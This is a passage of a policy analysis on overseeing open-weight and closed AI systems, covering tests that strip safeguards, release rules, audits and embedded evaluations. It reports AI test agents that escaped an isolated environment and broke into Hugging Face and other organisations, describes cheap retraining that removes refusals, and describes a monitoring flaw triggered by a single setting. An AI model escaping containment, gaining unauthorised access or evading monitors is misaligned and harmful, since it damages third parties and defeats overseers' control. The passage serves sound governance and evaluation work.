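The training made a large difference in biology. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. The altered version still fell short of the experts' 54% on finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access.

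In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but within the margin of error. Neither the altered model nor o3 could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system.

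OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area, and the company published the weights. The evidence supported that decision but had gaps. Wallace and colleagues had little training data for some skills, used fairly simple tools, and didn't try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A real attacker could do better on all three counts. On the other hand, the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what rival open-weight models could already do, because the researchers did not give those models the same harmful training.

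The comparison with o3 is informative only if o3 was well below High. According to METR (2025), a nonprofit that reviewed the method, o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of four biology evaluations. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in advance, but would not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but not how close either model was to High.

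METR's review considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before posting the review. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table lists eight as implemented. A regulator relying on such reviews should let reviewers publish without the developer's approval, except for details that would help attackers.

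Worst-case tests also go out of date, because people develop better tools and training methods for drawing more capability from the same published weights. Casper and colleagues call this unused potential a "capability overhang" and say that developers understand it poorly for open-weight models. A regulator could allow for this overhang by setting a margin below the danger threshold and retesting published models every year. If a model failed a later test, the regulator could at least warn hospitals and software companies.

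Even so, this test was much better than the usual one, which would have produced a score of zero on those biological threat questions. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release, so a rule requiring them would change what developers do.

### Assessments since then

Newer open-weight models are considerably stronger. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.AI published it on 16 June 2026 (CAISI, 2026). It completed its assessment on 8 July, more than three weeks after the weights came out, so the result could help defenders prepare but could no longer affect the release.

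The American and British institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July. Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). The test included 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit software flaws, and the most severe outcome is running any code the attacker chooses. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off.

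Z.AI specifically trained a later model, GLM-5.3, to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with these skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, but the score partly supports his warning. The Kimi K3 result doesn't refute it, because GLM-5.3 is a different model and finding a known flaw is a different task from turning one into a working attack.

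Scores like these show the minimum a model can do. If evaluators only prompt a model, a skilled attacker who retrains it may get it to do more than they measured. A regulator that wants to know the maximum has to run the kind of test that OpenAI did.

### How well safeguards survive publication

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested altered versions of models from Meta and Google. The altered models answered dangerous requests that the originals had been trained to refuse. One journalist's test is weak evidence about a whole industry. But the Financial Times' report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), also cites the creator of one tool for removing safeguards, who said that others had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads. These are his own figures, and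 downloads don't show how many people misused the models. Google called the technique a "known technical challenge facing all open models".

Researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI could defeat the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they examined, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said safeguards hardly impeded its own evaluations of recent open-weight models.

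Some open-weight models need little alteration to remove their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test on it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is slightly more favorable. It says the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, which implies that it blocked some, and that it resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. The two evaluators probably asked different questions. Their disagreement doesn't matter much when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because CAISI also says that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards.

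*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared models with and without their safeguards, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the difference in dangerous abilities grew with model size. A developer therefore can't rely on a worst-case test of a small model to show that a larger one from the same family is safe.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. One method, called unlearning, uses further training to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to suppress the knowledge rather than erase it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and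 cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues, so the expense would not deter a serious attacker.

Built-in safeguards are still worth having. Most people never try to remove them, and they can prevent a hospital's chatbot from accidentally giving a patient dangerous advice. But retraining can weaken them unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless training data eroded a model's safety behaviour. A hospital that retrains a model on its own records should retest it afterwards.

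### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data to try to prevent a model from ever learning it. Publishing the weights doesn't undo this filtering, because they contain no hidden knowledge for an attacker to unlock. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences. In the studies they summarise, filtered models resisted hostile retraining far better than models with safeguards added later, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks.

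Filtering is only relatively durable, however. It may resist thousands of training steps, but Casper and colleagues noted that an attack of that length may cost little. An attacker who has the missing documents can also supply them while using the model, for example through a search tool, and the model may be able to use the information in them. Filtering works best against people who don't know what to look for. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that it could also leave models "naive" and unable to recognise when someone was using them for harm.

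OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, after training both to stop refusing. Their biology scores were in line with their similar general abilities, so the reduction seemed to have had little effect. This is evidence against halving the data, but not against removing dangerous documents completely, since a model may still learn most of a subject from half the documents about it.

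Filtering training data is probably much less effective against cyberattacks. Some biological threats depend on specialised facts that a developer can remove while keeping the product useful. Hacking depends largely on programming, persistence and skilful use of tools, which are abilities customers pay for. In OpenAI's experiment, most of the altered model's failures in cybersecurity were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early. A future model could overcome those weaknesses by improving at ordinary office work, even if its training data included no hacking manuals.

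A developer has more control over deliberate training in cybersecurity. Z.AI chose to train GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and it could have left that training out of the published version. An attacker might add it back, but gpt-oss improved very little when OpenAI trained it on 264 challenges. That result came from one fairly weak model, so a regulator shouldn't assume that stronger models would be equally hard to improve.

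### The lag behind closed models

Open-weight models usually reach a given level of ability some months after closed ones. UK AISI's July 2026 analysis put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). When a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, governments and companies can therefore expect, and plan for, a model with that skill that anybody can download within about half a year.

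In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones in general ability by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (reported in *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The Singapore Consensus puts the lag at "only several months", citing Emberson's 2025 work for Epoch.

These estimates measure different things and shouldn't be averaged. Epoch's general estimate draws on subjects such as mathematics and programming, while UK AISI's covers only cybersecurity. An open-weight model might match a closed one on exam questions long before it matches it at sustained network attacks. The order could be reversed if the developer trained the model especially for cybersecurity, as Z.AI did. CAISI found such a difference in Z.AI's GLM-5.2, whose general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, while its cybersecurity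 skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. A hospital planning its defences should use the cybersecurity estimate, and a laboratory worried about pathogens would need a separate one for biology.

In the July test of Kimi K3, the best closed models averaged 20 of the most severe successes, and K3 had none. If open-weight models lag closed ones by at most seven months, one should reach a similar score by about February 2027, and sooner if closed models had reached that level well before July. Companies that need six months to replace vulnerable software should have started as soon as they saw the result. If they wait for proof that an open-weight model can do the same, their software will stay vulnerable for another six months.

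This kind of forecast requires evaluators to test closed models with their safeguards off. It also depends on developers continuing to publish their best models. If they stop, the lag will grow and some defences will have been put in place earlier than necessary, which is a fairly minor mistake.

### Which release rules reach whom

Open weights make the uniform tightened standard less attractive. Suppose a new release leads people to set up another 100 private deployments at the illustrative incident probability of 0.003. The 300 unmonitored deployments would then cause 0.9 expected incidents a year, and the incident probability allowed for each of the 800 monitored ones would have to fall from 0.0005 to 0.000125. Banks and hospitals would all have to become four times safer because of one developer's decision. Rules aimed at the release affect people who have more control over the problem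 than those banks and hospitals do.

| Rule | Who must comply | Who escapes | Policy response it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case test before publication | Developers under the regulator's authority | Foreign developers | Treating uninspected systems as unsafe |
| Tiered release | The same developers and their early users | Foreign developers | Treating uninspected systems as unsafe, and extending inspection |
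| Conditions on hosts | Download sites and companies that run models for customers | People with private copies | Extending inspection |
| Conditions on commercial distributors | Companies that sell products using the model | Criminals and private users | Regulating only what can be monitored |
| Export controls | Developers in the country imposing them | Developers elsewhere and holders of existing copies | Treating uninspected systems as unsafe |

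Under tiered release, a developer opens access in stages and moves to the next stage only if the evidence is good enough. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, because one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Tse and colleagues would allow full publication if the risk is acceptable even after people alter the model, limited or staged access if the risk is tolerable with further safeguards, and no access if the model crosses a "red line".

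The stages have to last long enough for people to learn from them. Z.AI delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot released its weights 11 days after the announcement. Both periods are much shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, although evaluators can start earlier if a developer gives them access before the announcement. A regulator should also be able to stop the final stage, because otherwise the delay will only postpone the harm.

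Developers should usually give early users access through an API and reserve the weights for a few evaluators who need them, because each additional organisation that holds the weights increases the risk of a leak. For illustration, if 100 approved organisations download the weights and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

Once a model is public, download sites become the main place to limit its spread. The altered versions on Hugging Face matter because most users couldn't make one themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for people with no special skill. A site that removes altered versions keeps them from casual users, though determined users can still exchange files privately.

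Sites currently have little legal reason to check the models people upload. War on the Rocks calls for Congress to begin extending software liability law to the distribution of AI models, but acknowledges that it is unclear how much responsibility platforms such as Hugging Face should bear. A sensible start would be a narrow duty to check whether an uploaded model is a stripped version of one that a regulator has listed as dangerous. Sites would not have to judge every small model that a student uploads. They would need good detection methods, since the developer's conditions of use often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy.

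Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers see requests and can keep logs. A regulator could require these companies to use tested versions and to investigate abuse. Their deployments would then be monitored even though the weights are public.

Regulators can find commercial distributors of open-weight models, such as a company that builds one into a medical product, and make them test the finished product and prove that the safeguards still work. The EU's code already treats a company as the provider of a model if the company's changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulating distributors would prevent accidents in ordinary businesses but would do almost nothing about misuse. Developers' licence terms have the same weakness. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite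 a ban in the licence.

**Export controls.** According to Lawfare, the American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two closed models in June was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. A government can enforce such an order on a closed model because the company controls access to it. Publishing a model's weights makes them available in every country at once, so requiring an export licence would in practice mean requiring a licence to publish.

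Just Security argues that controls on open models would be porous and would damage American innovation and influence, and it prefers to choose the form of release according to each model's risk. Its argument is strong against trying to keep a published model out of particular countries, but weaker against stopping a dangerous model from being published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments that use them should also offer a supervised alternative because, as Gomes warns in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, restrictions may push users towards suppliers that nobody can audit.

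American controls can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so China's own policy may matter more. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If China adopted them and its companies complied, fewer powerful models would become public and the lag behind closed models would probably lengthen. But a country that had planned its defences around a seven-month warning would still be wise to keep that timetable, because a single developer elsewhere could shorten the lag again.

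## How closed systems without API access change the analysis

A closed system has a holder that the regulator can usually identify, such as a company or a government department, whereas a regulator may never learn who is running a model whose weights have been published. If the law allows it, a court or regulator can order the holder of a closed system to give inspectors access. The obstacles are therefore legal, commercial or political. There may be no law that requires access, the company may want to protect trade secrets, or the holder may be a government that answers to no outside inspector.

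The main obstacle to inspection depends on who holds the system. A few well-known developers run the most capable models internally, and regulators mostly lack the legal right to examine these deployments. Regulators do have legal authority over a bank that runs a supplier's model on its own computers, but they may not know the model is there. They may know exactly who holds a foreign system but have no authority over the holder.

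The state itself holds military and classified systems. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) describes agreements that the US defence department made with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in June and July 2025 to develop prototypes, including for warfighting. The companies would build custom models for classified settings, partly by training them further on the department's own data, so tests of the public versions would show little about the custom ones.

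### Harm without a public release

A system with no outside users can still harm people other than its owner, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it had tried to isolate. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that hundreds of AI agents took part over more than two days. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that his office also alleges similar attacks on other organisations, including unauthorised access to government databases of health information. No court has tested these claims.

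Other developers have had similar problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that its internal models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. If the regulator in the running example counted the Hugging Face attack as a serious incident, it alone would use up the year's risk budget for all 1,000 deployments.

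Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They could read records of what the agents had done, and they asked for a fuller set when they found gaps. But they could not query the main model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

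The researchers also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote afterwards that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The researchers could describe what they found in the records, but they could not run the main model again to see how readily it would repeat the attack.

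### What can replace an API

A regulator without API access could ask for records of what a system has done, supervised sessions on the holder's own machines, or data on the model's internal activity. Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can substitute one resource for another. They varied how deep into the model the auditor could see, how many queries and responses it had, and how much computing power it used, measured by the size of the auditor's own program.

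For each combination of resources, r, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small neural network that predicts the answer to the audit question from what the auditor can see. They recorded the best score that any version of the probe achieved as P(r). If two combinations have the same P(r), the auditor can use either without losing accuracy, so there is no reason to demand deeper access that leaves P(r) unchanged. A better-designed probe might do more with the same resources, so P(r) is a lower bound on the accuracy those resources allow.

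The table shows the gains in three audit tasks. For the first task, the numbers are reductions in average error. For the other two, they are increases in a detection score, which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Audit task | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
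|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a gap between two groups | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Spot answers the developer has swapped | About 0.19 | Little after 100 queries | Little |
| Spot a language model's lies | 0.13 from the first internal layer | 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 |

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups:

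Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Both averages come from the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough queries and a large enough probe gains little from inspecting the model's internals. For this kind of question, data and computing power can almost completely replace deeper access.

The second task tested whether an auditor could detect cheating by the developer. For example, an auditor might ask a lending model about one applicant, and the developer might secretly return the model's answer about another. An auditor that saw only a yes or no scored 0.5, however many queries it made, because either answer could be genuine. It could detect the swap only by looking at the model's raw scores and internal layers.

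Lie detection fell between these extremes. The researchers used four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. On average, the probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing access, and fully made up for it in one of the four models.

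But the probes had learned to detect only one type of lie. On new types, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data often lowered the score slightly. A regulator that relied on such a probe could confidently misjudge a system that deceived people in an unfamiliar way.

The first two tasks used tiny models with five input values, so their exact results are weak evidence about a frontier system. The auditor also always had at least the model's outputs, which more computing power cannot replace. But those outputs need not come through an API. The lie-detection study used recorded transcripts, so a regulator could run a text-only version on logs from the company, once someone had labelled enough lies to train the probe. The company could still hand over misleading logs, and the second task suggests that inspectors would need deeper access to detect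 that.

### Embedded assessments, safety cases and sworn reports

In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside inspectors already work on site in banking and meat production.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing one setting could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester with only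 API access would probably have missed it.

Embedded evaluators still can't verify systems that fall outside their agreed scope or that the company never mentions. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Working on site also doesn't solve the problem that test results may not carry over to real-world use, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research raises in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

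A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer can make: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, other measures would prevent one, the system would behave well despite being able to cause one, or a credible AI adviser judges it safe. This format suits an internal system because the developer can state exactly which staff use it and what it is allowed to do.

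However, a regulator cannot determine whether a safety case's premises are true just by reading it. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have argued that an attack by its test agents was unlikely because they ran in an isolated environment. The reasoning would have been valid, but the environment was not isolated. Someone has to test the most important premises, preferably on the real system.

A third option is a sworn report, in which a named executive lists every internal system above some level of capability and every serious incident, and faces prosecution for lying. American law already requires chief executives to personally certify their companies' financial reports. Sworn reports are cheap, and they give executives a strong reason not to hide a system. But executives can swear only to what they know. Anthropic did not initially detect the incidents it later disclosed, so before it found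 them, an honest executive could have sworn that there had been none.

These methods work better together. The executive could swear that the list of systems is complete, the safety case could set out why each one is safe, and embedded evaluators could check a few systems and premises they choose themselves.

### Legal duties at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify as such an incident, because the definition concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in one. A better definition would depend on whether the incident affected outsiders, since Hugging Face suffered the same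 break-in whether or not OpenAI was running an evaluation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not cover the attack either. Illinois' SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its safety requirements. The law requires each developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The audit can establish whether a developer has done what the law requires, but one with an unambitious framework might still pass.

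The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the market. According to its preamble, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption's scope is unclear for AI research. A model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot is arguably essential to that product, while one that only runs experiments may not be.

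The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. If a police force later used such a system for ordinary investigations, the Act would apply to that use.

Where the Act does apply, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test it, and examine its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses or supplies misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

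A legal order may still produce less than a regulator hopes. Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. He sued on 16 November, and his complaint says that OpenAI had supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop, which The Vanguard USA cites. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the complaint is accurate, the state learned less from its subpoena than three invited researchers learned in six days.

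Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also claims the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. A lawsuit may eventually force the company to disclose more, but probably too late to prevent harm from the systems it is running now.

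### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic chose its first evaluator, Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. It admitted there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

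AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

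The companies and the evaluators then argued over publication. Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, both developers were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", so the right of approval falls short of his pledge.

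OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. The table summarises the terms, which the blogger thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
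| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful, but they don't amount to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms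 the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although such checks were a central purpose of the idea.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Even with these limits, the four organisations will see training records and unreleased models that no American regulator is entitled to inspect routinely. But both pledges are voluntary, and either company could end its programme if an evaluator found something embarrassing.

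### Objections from secrecy and security

Developers reasonably fear that evaluators will take valuable secrets to rivals. An on-site evaluator may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators company-managed computers, limiting their access to what the task requires, and screening anything they take away. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised, and a similar rule could keep AI evaluators from moving straight to a competitor. With such restrictions, evaluators might pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a rival.

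Developers have discussed having their staff observe evaluators at work, which would reduce leaks but might discourage employees from raising concerns. Confidentiality can also keep the public from seeing evidence it needs to judge a risk. A sensible compromise is to let the developer request redactions to protect secrets but not to hide unfavourable findings, and to let the evaluator say whether the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has roughly these terms. A regulator with security clearance should see the unredacted report.

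Security is a better argument against remote access than against inspection. An outside evaluator who connects over the internet needs credentials, and if those credentials give deep access, a thief who steals them could copy the weights. Having the evaluator work in a locked room at the developer's offices avoids most of that danger.

Developers also worry about lawsuits. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court made the bank hand over a report by its security consultant. A developer that volunteers for an assessment may therefore create evidence against itself, a risk that a rival can avoid by refusing. This is a good reason to make assessments compulsory for every frontier developer. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish. Such a clause would let a developer hide unfavorable results unless the withdrawal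 was public, in which case outsiders could draw their own conclusions.

A shortage of evaluators is harder to overcome. Few organisations can do this work, and those that send staff to one developer's offices may have fewer people to test models before release. A government that made embedded assessments compulsory would have to start with the largest developers and pay to train more evaluators.

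### Which response suits each kind of closed system

For internal deployments, a regulator should extend inspection and treat uninspected systems as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer is easy to find, holds the evidence and can afford to produce it. This restriction has to apply to internal use. For example, the law could require an evaluator to test the barriers around highly capable agents before a developer gives them internet access or lets them run without human supervision. The regulator would then have little reason to tighten the standard for everyone else.

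Civilian regulators will seldom get access to military and classified systems, and some civilian limits would make little sense for a model that an army bought for offensive cyber operations. The realistic option is inspection by cleared officials who do not report to the commanders using the system. Pistillo and Stix want American agencies to set the expected test results in advance, begin field tests with unclassified information and low stakes, and award a full production contract only if the prototype meets the agreed criteria. In effect, this treats a system as unsafe until shown otherwise. But the department that wants the system also judges the evidence, so legislators should require a second opinion from outside the department.

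Regulators can best oversee private installations by starting with the supplier. A regulator could require suppliers to test the model and keep a list of the customers running it, then inspect the safeguards of a sample of those customers. It could presume that an installation was unsafe only if the customer used it for high-risk work, such as controlling medical equipment, because a small firm that uses a model to sort invoices should not need an inspection. The regulator would have to treat a company that built its own model like any other developer.

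A country can require foreign companies to accept inspection before they sell AI services there, but this gives its regulator no power over a system that never enters its market. Governments can also agree to inspections, as they do for nuclear sites, though the access may be limited. In nuclear inspections, states must consent to each inspector, may send their own representatives to accompany them, and let them into only agreed points within declared sites. Without even that much access, a regulator can't inspect the foreign system, and presuming it unsafe has no effect on whoever holds it. The regulator can then set rules only for the systems it can monitor, and should tighten them only if that would reduce total harm by enough to justify the added burden. If the main danger is a cyberattack from abroad, a hospital would probably gain more from better network security than from a stricter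 standard for its own chatbot.
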